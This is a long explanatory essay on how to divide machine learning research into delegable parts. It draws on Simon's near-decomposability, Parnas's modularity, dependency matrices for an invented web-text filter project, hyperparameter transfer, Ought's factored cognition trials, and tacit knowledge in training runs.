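Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the advantage of working in stable pieces with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go. If he has to put it down, it falls apart and he starts again. Hora makes subassemblies of ten parts that hold together when he puts them down. He joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself). When the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

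Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Let S(k) be the average number of steps it takes to assemble k pieces. Before adding the last piece, the watchmaker has to assemble the other k − 1, and he has to repeat all of that work if an interruption ruins the attempt. He needs 1/0.99 attempts on average, so:

S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) ÷ 0.99

Starting from S(0) = 0, this works out as:

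S(k) = 100 × (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1)

Assembling ten pieces takes about 10.6 steps, so Hora's 111 assemblies take about 1,174 steps. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to assemble 1,000 pieces, so Hora is almost 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own answer was four thousand. Saltzer (1996) explains in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of MIT teaching notes, that Simon mistakenly multiplied by the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly.

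Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With a 0.1% chance of interruption, the same method makes him only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. With no interruptions he is slower, because he needs 1,110 steps instead of 1,000. Dividing work adds steps, which is worthwhile when unfinished work is easy to lose. In a machine learning project, a job may crash or an engineer may have to leave for something more urgent, but a dataset that someone has already built, checked and saved is not lost.

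Simon was explaining why the complex systems that survive tend to consist of stable parts. Saltzer points out that this is different from advising designers to start with a hierarchy. The right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones. The story also depends on ten parts of a watch holding together without the other 990, which they can do only if the parts don't depend too much on one another.

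### Near-decomposable systems

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At first, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

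To describe this mathematically, we can write down a table of numbers rᵢⱼ, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference. If we list cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is zero or at most some small value ε. Simon drew two conclusions about systems like this:

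- In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each group depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) worked out the mathematics of approximating a system as a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system, which has a single variable for each subsystem. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) showed that the accuracy of this approximation depends partly on the maximum degree of coupling between subsystems. A planner who finds many weak links and one strong link between parts of a project should therefore worry most about the strong one.

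People working on nearly separate parts of a project can work independently for a while, but eventually they need to exchange summaries. For example, the engineer who chooses the training settings needs to know how many tokens the data filter keeps and roughly what kinds of text they come from, but she doesn't need to read the filter's code.

The comparison with heat has limits. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argues that the connections between groups are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. In DeepSeek's failed rounding experiment, for example, a small change had a large effect.

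### Dividing by the decisions that may change

Simon's theory describes what a good division looks like, but a planner still has to find one. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each module should hide a decision that is likely to change. He compared two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index from lines of text. One design followed the order of processing, with separate modules for reading, rearranging, sorting and printing the lines. Most of these modules relied on the same way of storing text in memory, so changing the storage meant changing most of the program. In the other design, which followed his rule, only one module depended on how the program stored its text. The rest accessed the text through a fixed set of functions, so a change to the storage affected only that one module.

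Plans for machine learning projects often follow the order of processing too, from collecting and filtering pages to training and testing the model. Suppose the research lead plans this way and the filter deletes every page with a quality score below 0.6. If the first results suggest that 0.5 would be better, an engineer has to run the filter again and rebuild the dataset. If the filter instead stores a score beside each page, anyone can change the cutoff when loading the text. The lead expects the cutoff to change, so the extra storage is worthwhile.

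Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the history of computer design, added an economic argument in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*. Decisions inside what they call a hidden module don't affect the other modules. Visible modules contain design rules, which the designers of hidden modules must follow so that the modules work together. In the filter example, the format of the quality scores is a design rule, and the way the filter calculates them is hidden, so engineers can try several filters and keep the best one without changing anything else.

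Testing parts separately can save a lot of compute. Suppose a project has four parts with three possible versions of each, which makes 81 combinations. If the parts are independent, the team can train one baseline model, then one more for each of the two alternatives to each part, or nine models in total. At 500 GPU-hours per small model, that takes 4,500 GPU-hours. Training all 81 combinations would take 40,500, more than the lead's whole budget for experiments.

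### A dependency matrix for the web-text filter

Planners can look for independent parts with a dependency matrix, also called a design structure matrix. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) explains how to build one. The planner lists every task as both a row and a column, then marks a cell if the row's task needs information from the column's task. She then reorders the tasks, keeping rows and columns in the same order, to get as many marks as possible below the diagonal, where a mark means that the information comes from an earlier task. If two tasks need each other's results, no order will put both marks below the diagonal, and the tasks form a coupled block.

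In a 12-task example, reordering leaves one block of four interdependent tasks and another of three, while the other five tasks are not part of any loop. Eppinger and colleagues also mapped the design of a powertrain component at General Motors and found four blocks of tightly linked tasks, with only a few tasks connecting the blocks. This is a real case of near-decomposability, although the blocks may partly reflect the company's departments, as Conway's law would predict. General Motors also had documents describing its process, whereas someone planning new research usually has to guess at the dependencies.

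A matrix that records every dependency can make the whole project look coupled, so Eppinger and colleagues rate the strength of each one. A dependency is weak if the missing information has little effect, or if the executor can guess it well enough to start.

The matrix below covers six items in the web-text filter project. The data pipeline extracts text from pages, removes duplicates and stores the result. The tokenizer splits text into tokens. The training recipe is the set of choices about how the model learns, and scale-up means settling the plan for the large run. The numbers are invented and represent the lead's judgment of how strong each dependency is, with 2 for strong and 1 for weak.

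| Needs information from: | Pipeline | Tokenizer | Filter | Recipe | Evaluations | Scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline** | – | | 1 | | | |
| **Tokenizer** | 1 | – | 1 | | | |
| **Filter** | 2 | | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Recipe** | | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| **Evaluations** | | | 2 | | – | |
| **Scale-up** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

The pipeline and the tokenizer don't depend strongly on anything else. The text-preparation engineer can work on the pipeline alone, and the lead can keep the company's existing tokenizer.

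The other four items form a block. The filter and the recipe affect each other because the filter determines how much text is available and the recipe determines how many times the model trains on it. The best cutoff for the filter depends on the tests, which in turn depend on which pages the filter removes. The recipe also depends on scale-up, since the best recipe for a small model may not suit a large one. The filter depends on scale-up only weakly, because the lead already knows how long the large run will be and can repeat pages in small runs as often as the large run will.

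The lead could give the whole block to one person, but Eppinger and colleagues warn that this makes a plan look simpler while hiding its hardest problems. She could instead start with a guess at some of the missing information, which engineers call tearing. For example, the evaluation engineer can read a sample of the pages that the filter removes and settle on the tests before the first run. If the guess is wrong, the team will have to change the tests and repeat some work. The lead manages the link between the filter and the recipe herself, because a wrong guess there could change which filter wins.

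### Why testing one change at a time misleads

Suppose the lead assigns the filter and the recipe to different agents. One tests the new filter with the old recipe, and the other tests a new recipe with the old filter. In the invented results below, each score is an average over many runs.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter** | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| **New filter** | 50.4 | 50.5 |

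The agents report gains of 0.4 and 0.6, and both are right. If the lead adds the gains together, she expects a score of 51.0 from using both changes, but the real score is 50.5. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 50.5 − 50.4 − 50.6 + 50.0 = −0.5

The new filter makes the model slightly worse when used with the new recipe, so the best choice is the new recipe with the old filter. Neither agent could have discovered this alone. Such leftover coupling is one reason separately finished components can perform worse than expected when a team combines them.

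One possible cause is repetition. If the new recipe makes more passes over the text and the new filter leaves less of it, a model trained with both may see the same pages too often. Two changes that do nothing separately may also help together, and a team that tests one change at a time would reject both.

Measuring an interaction takes many runs. It combines four noisy scores, while a simple comparison uses two, so the same precision takes twice as many runs of each configuration. The lead's small runs are so noisy that she would need dozens to reliably detect an interaction of half a point. Six items also make 15 pairs, far too many for her to test, but the matrix gives her a reason to start with the filter and the recipe.

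If someone has already chosen the recipe for the large run, she can save compute by comparing the filters under that recipe alone. The recipe becomes a design rule, and she no longer needs the left-hand column of the table. But this only works if she can translate the large run's recipe into settings for a small model.

### Hyperparameter transfer as an interface

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each update. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with its width, roughly the number of units in each layer, so a team can't simply reuse a small model's best value on a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that searching again at full size is often prohibitively expensive.

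In 2021, Yang and colleagues introduced a way around this called maximal update parametrization. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) summarises the rule for hidden layers, which lie between a network's input and output. As the network gets wider, the team reduces the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width and makes the random starting weights smaller. Each update then changes the weights by about the same fraction at any width. If the best learning rate for hidden layers is 0.008 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as wide.

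This works as an interface between two parts of the project. The people tuning the recipe find a value on a small model, and the people preparing the large run calculate theirs from it. The recipe's dependence on scale-up falls from 2 to 1 in the matrix. The coupled block shrinks to the filter, recipe and evaluations, and scale-up can follow once those are settled.

Recent experiments give the method some support. In *μpscaling small models* (2026), researchers widened trained models and found that the best settings generally transferred across widths. Their language models reached a width of 2,048, which is small compared with frontier models. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the learning rate also transferred across depth (the number of layers) under several rules for adjusting to depth. Dey and colleagues had found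 that one of these rules worked less well, so the right rule for depth isn't settled.

It's also unclear how much of maximal update parametrization a team needs. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that changing only the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into numbers made hyperparameters transfer essentially as well in the usual setup as with the full method.

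Whether transferring hyperparameters from a small model to a large one saves computing power depends on the problem. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) call transfer "fast" if the penalty for using a small model's settings shrinks faster, as models grow, than the performance gap between a finite model and an infinitely large one. They prove that transfer is more efficient than tuning the large model directly if and only if it is fast in this sense. They also construct problems in which transfer is no better than direct tuning, even with maximal update parametrization.

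The method can also fail in practice. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that approximate particle-physics calculations, used transfer to set the learning rate for one type of network, but in another case training became clearly unstable at large sizes. The study also didn't use transfer for regularization settings, which discourage a network from memorising its data, because transfer generally doesn't work for those settings. According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and a team also has to adjust weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, for it to keep working later.

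That last limit matters to the lead because the large run is 100 times as long as her small ones. Before relying on the interface, she should ask for evidence that the rule correctly predicts the best learning rate across several model sizes and at least two training lengths. Transfer also applies only to training settings. It can't be used to predict how a filter's advantage will change in a larger model, so she still needs to test the filters on two sizes of model.

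### How people divide planning tasks

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues studied how people choose subgoals in much simpler problems. In their example, someone wants to walk from work to the post office but rarely takes that route. She might first go to a café she knows, even though this may make the walk slightly longer, because planning the rest of the route is easier from there.

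Their model represents a task as a graph, a set of points with links between them, and the planner has to get from one point to another. Each plan has a value:

value = −(number of points in the plan) − (time spent planning)

The best set of subgoals gives the highest average value over all the journeys the planner might have to make. Which set is best also depends on how the planner searches for a route. Correa and colleagues modelled four search methods, from wandering at random to checking every point in order of distance. If the best way to divide a research project also depends on how the planner searches, the best division for a person may not be the best one for an AI agent, but the study didn't test that.

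The researchers analysed 11,117 graph tasks and tested 806 people on 30 of them. People's choices fitted the model better than they fitted two other theories of how an ideal planner would divide a task, but they fitted a simple rule called betweenness centrality best. A point has high betweenness if it lies on many of the shortest routes between other points, like a bridge over a river that divides a city. The rule is consistent with the model, which implies that such points make good subgoals.

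This is good evidence that people choose subgoals that many routes share. The closest equivalent in the filter project may be the set of tests, since every comparison between filters has to use it. But the study is weak evidence about how well people divide research. Its tasks had a fixed set of possible moves, while researchers often learn what is possible only by running experiments. In the model, one planner also makes the whole journey, so nobody has to explain a subtask to anyone else.

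The graph tasks also leave out coupling between subtasks. The best route from the café to the post office doesn't depend on how the walker reached the café, but the best training recipe can depend on which filter produced the text. Someone who chooses subgoals well on a graph could still miss this kind of dependence.

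## How much can be done by people who see only one part

After choosing where to divide a project, a planner still has to decide how much each executor needs to know about the rest. Factored cognition, the extreme case, means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, each answered by someone who sees little of the rest. In 2018, the non-profit research lab Ought started testing how well this works, first with people and later with language models.

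### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up some facts but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy can in turn delegate to 100 copies of its own.

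With two levels of copies, 10,101 people do about 2,500 hours of work, more than most people do in a year. A third level brings the total to about 250,000 hours. More levels can increase the total almost without limit, but nobody has more than 15 minutes to understand anything. The factored cognition hypothesis is that a group like this can still solve hard problems if the pieces are small and mostly independent.

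Ought wanted machine learning to help with open-ended questions, where no quick test shows whether an answer is good. If people could break their thinking into small steps, a model could learn to imitate the steps and repeat them many times. A later Ought tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that people can supervise a model's reasoning more easily when its steps are explicit. Likewise, if the hypothesis holds for the project in the web-text filter example, the research lead can delegate nearly all of it with short briefs and check each piece separately.

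This goes further than ordinary teamwork, because an engineer on a large model project usually knows what the project is for, even if she works on only one small part.

### Question trees and relays

Ought's first group trials used Mosaic, a web application that shows each participant one question. The participant can answer it or ask subquestions, which go to other people. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In all but one session, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds for each contribution.

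One person could answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but a group that divided it up needed at least one to two hours. The participants therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The 90-second limit also made people rush. Ought decided it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

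Some of this time goes to writing subquestions, which takes time even for someone working alone, and some goes to each new person understanding a subquestion. In July 2018, Ought proposed comparing a group with one person who does the whole breakdown, which would have separated the two, but the December figures only compare the group with someone answering the question in the normal way.

The relay trials were less strict. Each participant could see the whole problem and everyone's notes, but had only ten minutes before the next person took over. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four of them.

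That result is less poor than it looks, because the 281 attempts gave each of the 40 problems only about 70 minutes on average, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so Ought couldn't tell how many of the failures the handovers caused.

In the longest relay, 41 people worked on the same puzzle, and one wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody had enough time to understand the program and find the mistake. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading the problem and the earlier notes, and made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full puzzle. Ought found that participants needed several attempts to learn to help the next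 person instead of making as much progress as possible themselves.

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of checking an answer. Checking is often easier, and the trees of subquestions needed to produce answers had become extremely large. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new experiments. Two experts read a whole music review and gave different answers to a question about it, one honest and the other meant to mislead. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters, had to choose the honest answer after asking up to six questions. Each question started the same process again with a different judge.

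The trees still grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good ways to divide the questions as they tried to win, but they mostly found tactics that suited the rules of the game or the music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to concentrate on finding strategies, and gave the job to its own staff. A group of executors may likewise fail to work out a good division of a project as they go.

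### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested arguments that its staff had already divided into steps. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The same person then wrote an argument for the claim, using subclaims and quotations that supported them. Somebody else added quotations to rebut each step.

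The judges never saw the review. One judge might see the main claim with its subclaims and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see one subclaim and its quotations. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed. For comparison, it also asked people to judge the claims alone, or with quotations but no subclaims. It collected 2,722 judgments in total.

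| What the judges were given | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only the claims were guessing. Together, judges who saw single steps rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. The last two rows are too close to show that subclaims helped.

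The figures also depend on how Ought combined the judgments. It chose the cutoffs after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. For the full arguments, a step failed if roughly the lowest of the judges' estimates was below 23%, so one sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. When Ought instead used the median estimate and a cutoff of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. The study is therefore evidence that isolated judges can catch some bad arguments, but not that they can do so reliably.

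Requiring every step to pass also makes a sound argument more likely to be rejected the longer it is. Suppose judges correctly pass a sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A sound argument with n steps then passes with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 66% for four steps, 35% for ten and 12% for 20. Asking several people to judge each step helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

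In this study, Ought examined the errors under another cutoff, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked that some of the evidence was missing. One claim was about a film with a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The clues to their age were scattered through the review, and the person writing the rebuttal couldn't fit them into a 200-character quotation.

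This is another example of coupling, because the meaning of one sentence depends on sentences elsewhere in the review. Coupling also affected the true claims. The judges rejected 12 of them, and half of those had ambiguous or indirect evidence, such as a paragraph that is clearly positive overall but has no single sentence that shows it.

In eight of those 12 cases, mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to the error. The judges depended on someone who had read everything, and they couldn't correct that person's mistakes. Ought's staff had also chosen claims that suited short arguments, so the method might do worse on claims other people chose.

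### Language models as the isolated workers

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, ran a similar test with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was poor at arithmetic, so the researchers checked whether it did better when it worked in steps. They gave it ten solved examples that showed either every intermediate step or only the answer, and then a new calculation such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6.

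In a second test, the researchers defined functions in terms of other functions. GPT-3 had to list the values it needed, work out each one, and then combine them, with separate prompts for listing and combining. This is closer to factored cognition than the first test, in which the model could see all its earlier steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Levels of nesting | Arithmetic in steps | Arithmetic directly | Functions in parts | Functions directly |
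|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting the work helped a great deal at first. Padding the direct version with spaces to the same length didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from letting the model produce more text. But accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. In the arithmetic test, the share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80%, which EleutherAI took as a sign that the individual steps had become too hard.

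The researchers designed the decomposition, since their examples showed GPT-3 how to divide each problem. Their published example for combining values contains errors. For instance, it gives f(5) as 5 and then uses the correct value, 44. If the prompts in the experiment had similar errors, those errors may have worsened the model's results.

Worked solutions barely helped GPT-3 on harder word problems. It scored between 21% and 22% with or without them, and random guessing would have scored 20%. The solutions left out some of the reasoning, and the problems didn't all follow one procedure. Splitting helped most where the researchers already knew a procedure and could write it down.

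*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) applied a procedure fixed in advance to much longer material. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could check each summary against the text directly below it without reading the book. A few of the finished summaries were as good as ones written by people, but most were clearly worse, and they often read like lists of events. A detail that matters only at the end of a novel can easily be left out of an early summary, because nothing up to that point shows that it matters.

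In Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people did even more of the splitting. The researchers wrote programs that divided questions about scientific papers, such as which placebo a medical trial used, into smaller questions for a language model. When an answer was wrong, they looked for the step that caused the error, rewrote that part of the program and tried again. Accuracy improved on all three of their tasks. Dividing the work made it possible to find a faulty step, but somebody who understood the whole task had to find it and fix it.

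Ought had also tried training a model to write the subquestions. In 2019, its system based on GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, correctly answered about 30% of a set of complex questions by searching the web. On estimation problems, its steps matched a person's only 15% of the time. Later models are far better at writing their own decompositions, but these early results can't show whether those decompositions are good.

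### A new argument for isolation

Ought isolated people so that their thinking would be easy to record and check. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models may work better when they cannot see the rest of the project, which is a different reason to isolate them.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on the same problems alone and surrounded by irrelevant text, and found that the extra text shortened their reasoning. Shorter reasoning isn't always worse, but a planner wouldn't want the length of a model's reasoning to depend on leftover material from another task. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that interference builds up when a model does a long chain of reasoning in one context. It argues for separate subtasks that each start with a clean context, but leaves open how large they should be.

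*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) applies the same idea to planning. It proposes dividing a task until a model can handle each piece, and also dividing the reasoning about how to split the task, with separate contexts for the pieces. This would spread the planner's work across several workers who each see only part of it. Ought's participants had trouble working this way, although models may not share their limits.

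Another approach is to calculate how to split a task. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025), from Columbia University, criticizes existing methods for relying on rules of thumb from a person or an agent. Its method translates a task into a formal set of constraints and splits it according to a measure of its complexity. Agents did considerably better with this method on logic puzzles and database queries. Research projects rarely start with a complete list of constraints, so somebody would still have to frame the problem first.

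None of these papers tests the full hypothesis. A model that solves a subproblem better on its own may still be solving the wrong subproblem.

### Whether someone has to hold the whole problem

The main objection to factored cognition is that understanding is more than a collection of answers. A researcher three weeks into a project sees a new plot and remembers a similar odd result from the first week. She may never have written it down, because it didn't seem important at the time. In a factored project, the person who saw the odd result has already handed in an answer and left, and nobody else knows to ask about it.

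Some concepts also take a long time to learn. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve the next exercise because she has done the earlier ones. A hundred people who each spend 15 minutes on that exercise won't have the same preparation. Even if most of a project divides well, a single piece that doesn't can delay the rest.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the trials were far too small and too short to refute it. The Mosaic sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time and the relays about 47, while the thought experiment needs thousands of hours for a single question. Ought called its 2018 trials exploratory and said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". A larger group could also spend much of its effort writing down what it had learned, or asking how to approach the problem before trying to solve it. This might give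 the group a written form of the understanding that a single researcher develops.

This is a fair defence of the hypothesis in principle. But a trial that is too small to refute the hypothesis can't support it either, and Ought's larger trees were often impossible to finish. A planner also needs a good reason to split a question among isolated people if doing so takes at least six times as long as giving it to one person, as it did in Mosaic. She might have one if no single person can do the work, or if the work is so important that she wants to check every step.

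In most research projects, the planner can let people see much more than their own part. The agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers shared their findings and code, and the people who watched GPT-4's training run all had other jobs on the project. Neither team relied on people or agents who saw only one part, though neither case compares sharing with isolation.

### What the research lead can isolate

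Some work in the web-text filter project needs almost no context. The lead can give ten agents 200 removed pages each and ask them to mark which are spam, duplicates or nonsense. The right answer for one page rarely depends on the answer for another, and she can check a sample herself.

The same ten agents could easily miss that the filter had made the model worse at mathematics. Each might find four or five forum pages with worked solutions, judge them useful, and correctly report that they made up only a small part of the removed text. Somebody has to compare the removed pages with the ones the filter kept, and notice that hardly any worked solutions are left, to see the problem. Adding more agents who only read removed pages wouldn't help.

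The lead could add that comparison as another task, but only if she has already thought of it. Ought's judges had the same weakness. They could assess the evidence in front of them but had trouble noticing what the argument's writer had left out. The lead can reduce the risk by letting executors report that they can't answer from the material they have, and by asking one person who didn't divide the work to read the original pages, the test results and the agents' reports together. Whoever divided the work is likely to overlook the same things again.

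## Writing instructions when much of the knowledge is unwritten

An executor depends on the brief for almost everything it knows about the project, and the research lead can include only what she thinks of. People who are good at a job do many parts of it without thinking. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and said that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger find the friend in a crowd.

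### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had already built one could put together the simpler version in a few days. To study how tacit knowledge moves between laboratories, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Many had to ask for more help after a first failure.

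Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* interview. The laser has a large capacitor connected to its top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the wire's length mattered.

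Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked.

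Collins studied only one device, and he didn't claim that building it from papers was impossible. Some of the gaps were also deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. But even with a later article that included scale drawings and part numbers, one American group still telephoned the authors before starting and changed the electrode material as a result.

### Which gaps a better brief can fill

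*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a similar case. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. Western laboratories couldn't match the measurement until 1999, when a group in Glasgow managed it with a visiting Russian colleague. He taught them to hang the crystal on a very short thread, to save time in trial runs by pumping less air out of the chamber, and to keep adjusting the apparatus for days before believing a poor result. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but readers could easily have taken the drawing for a rough sketch.

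Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. The examples below are from the invented web-text filter project.

| Kind | Why it is missing from the instructions | Example | What the lead can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back or has no room for it | An engineer's notes on failed runs | Ask for it and add it to the brief |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the newcomer needs it, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | An old copy of the data that the whole team avoids | Watch a short trial and revise the brief |
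| Ostensive | It is easier to show than to describe | How a harmless jump in the training error looks | Attach examples |
| Unrecognised | The expert has a useful habit without knowing that it matters | Always clearing old files before a run | Watch the expert work |
| Uncognizable | People can't explain how they do it | A feeling that a plot looks wrong | Ask an experienced person to look |

A better brief can supply anything that people could write down but haven't, which covers concealed knowledge and knowledge left out because of mismatched salience. Attached examples can supply much of the ostensive knowledge. People can't describe an unrecognised habit in a brief until someone notices it, and they can pass on uncognizable skills only by working together.

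Collins later described another kind, which belongs to a community rather than any one person. Reviewing Collins's 2010 book on the subject, Taber (2013) says people rely on this collective knowledge to interpret social contexts. In machine learning, researchers' sense of what makes a baseline fair is probably partly collective, and it changes as they criticise one another's work. The lead can name the right baseline for one comparison, but that won't teach the executor to choose the next one.

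### What this knowledge looks like in a training run

Training reports usually leave out the details that would help another team. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published reports show only what worked and leave out late-night debugging and bugs that quietly damage a run. Hugging Face, which develops open models and software, had to restart training its SmolLM3 model after a trillion tokens.

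An early exception was OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 992 processors. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's development notes, including the full logbook. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the project, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

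To restart a run manually, the engineers paused it, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and continued from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. A team can write this procedure down or automate it. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), an Argonne National Laboratory lecture for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models, covers automatic restarts and other lessons from real runs.

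Loss divergences required more judgment. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and it diverges when it rises and doesn't come back down. Zhang and colleagues found that they could recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to decide which one. They had noticed two warning signs, which were that the values in the network's last layer rose sharply and that a scaling factor, used to keep very small numbers from rounding to zero, dropped to zero. They therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the last layer's values would fall. The scaling factor is easy to read off, but it is harder to predict how the last layer will behave after a restart.

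Some of their other attempts failed. They switched to a simpler optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters, but switched back when progress soon stalled. Early in the run, they also lowered the limit on the size of gradients, the signals that determine each update, from 1.0 to 0.3, which made training more stable.

The same kind of change didn't solve the problem for Marin, an open project that had loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The team lowered its gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.2, then tried limiting or skipping unusually large updates, but the spikes continued. After 80,000 steps they became unavoidable. The engineers rebuilt the optimizer's saved state and tried a different optimizer, but this helped only briefly. Finally they added QK-Norm, which keeps certain values in the attention layers within a normal range, and the spikes disappeared.

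More experience would not necessarily have led the Marin team to a better decision. An agent that had read about OPT might reasonably have started with the gradient limit too. Experts also disagreed about whether the spikes mattered. Some told the team that the run was already doomed, while others the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out, partly because a smaller model had trained well without it.

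Marin's engineers also found that their training data contained questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test. They had changed the data-preparation code to leave out the test file, but the cluster still had a cached copy of the dataset from before the change. Training on test questions usually raises a score, but this model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model because it had learned the questions in a different format. Someone who checked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed the problem.

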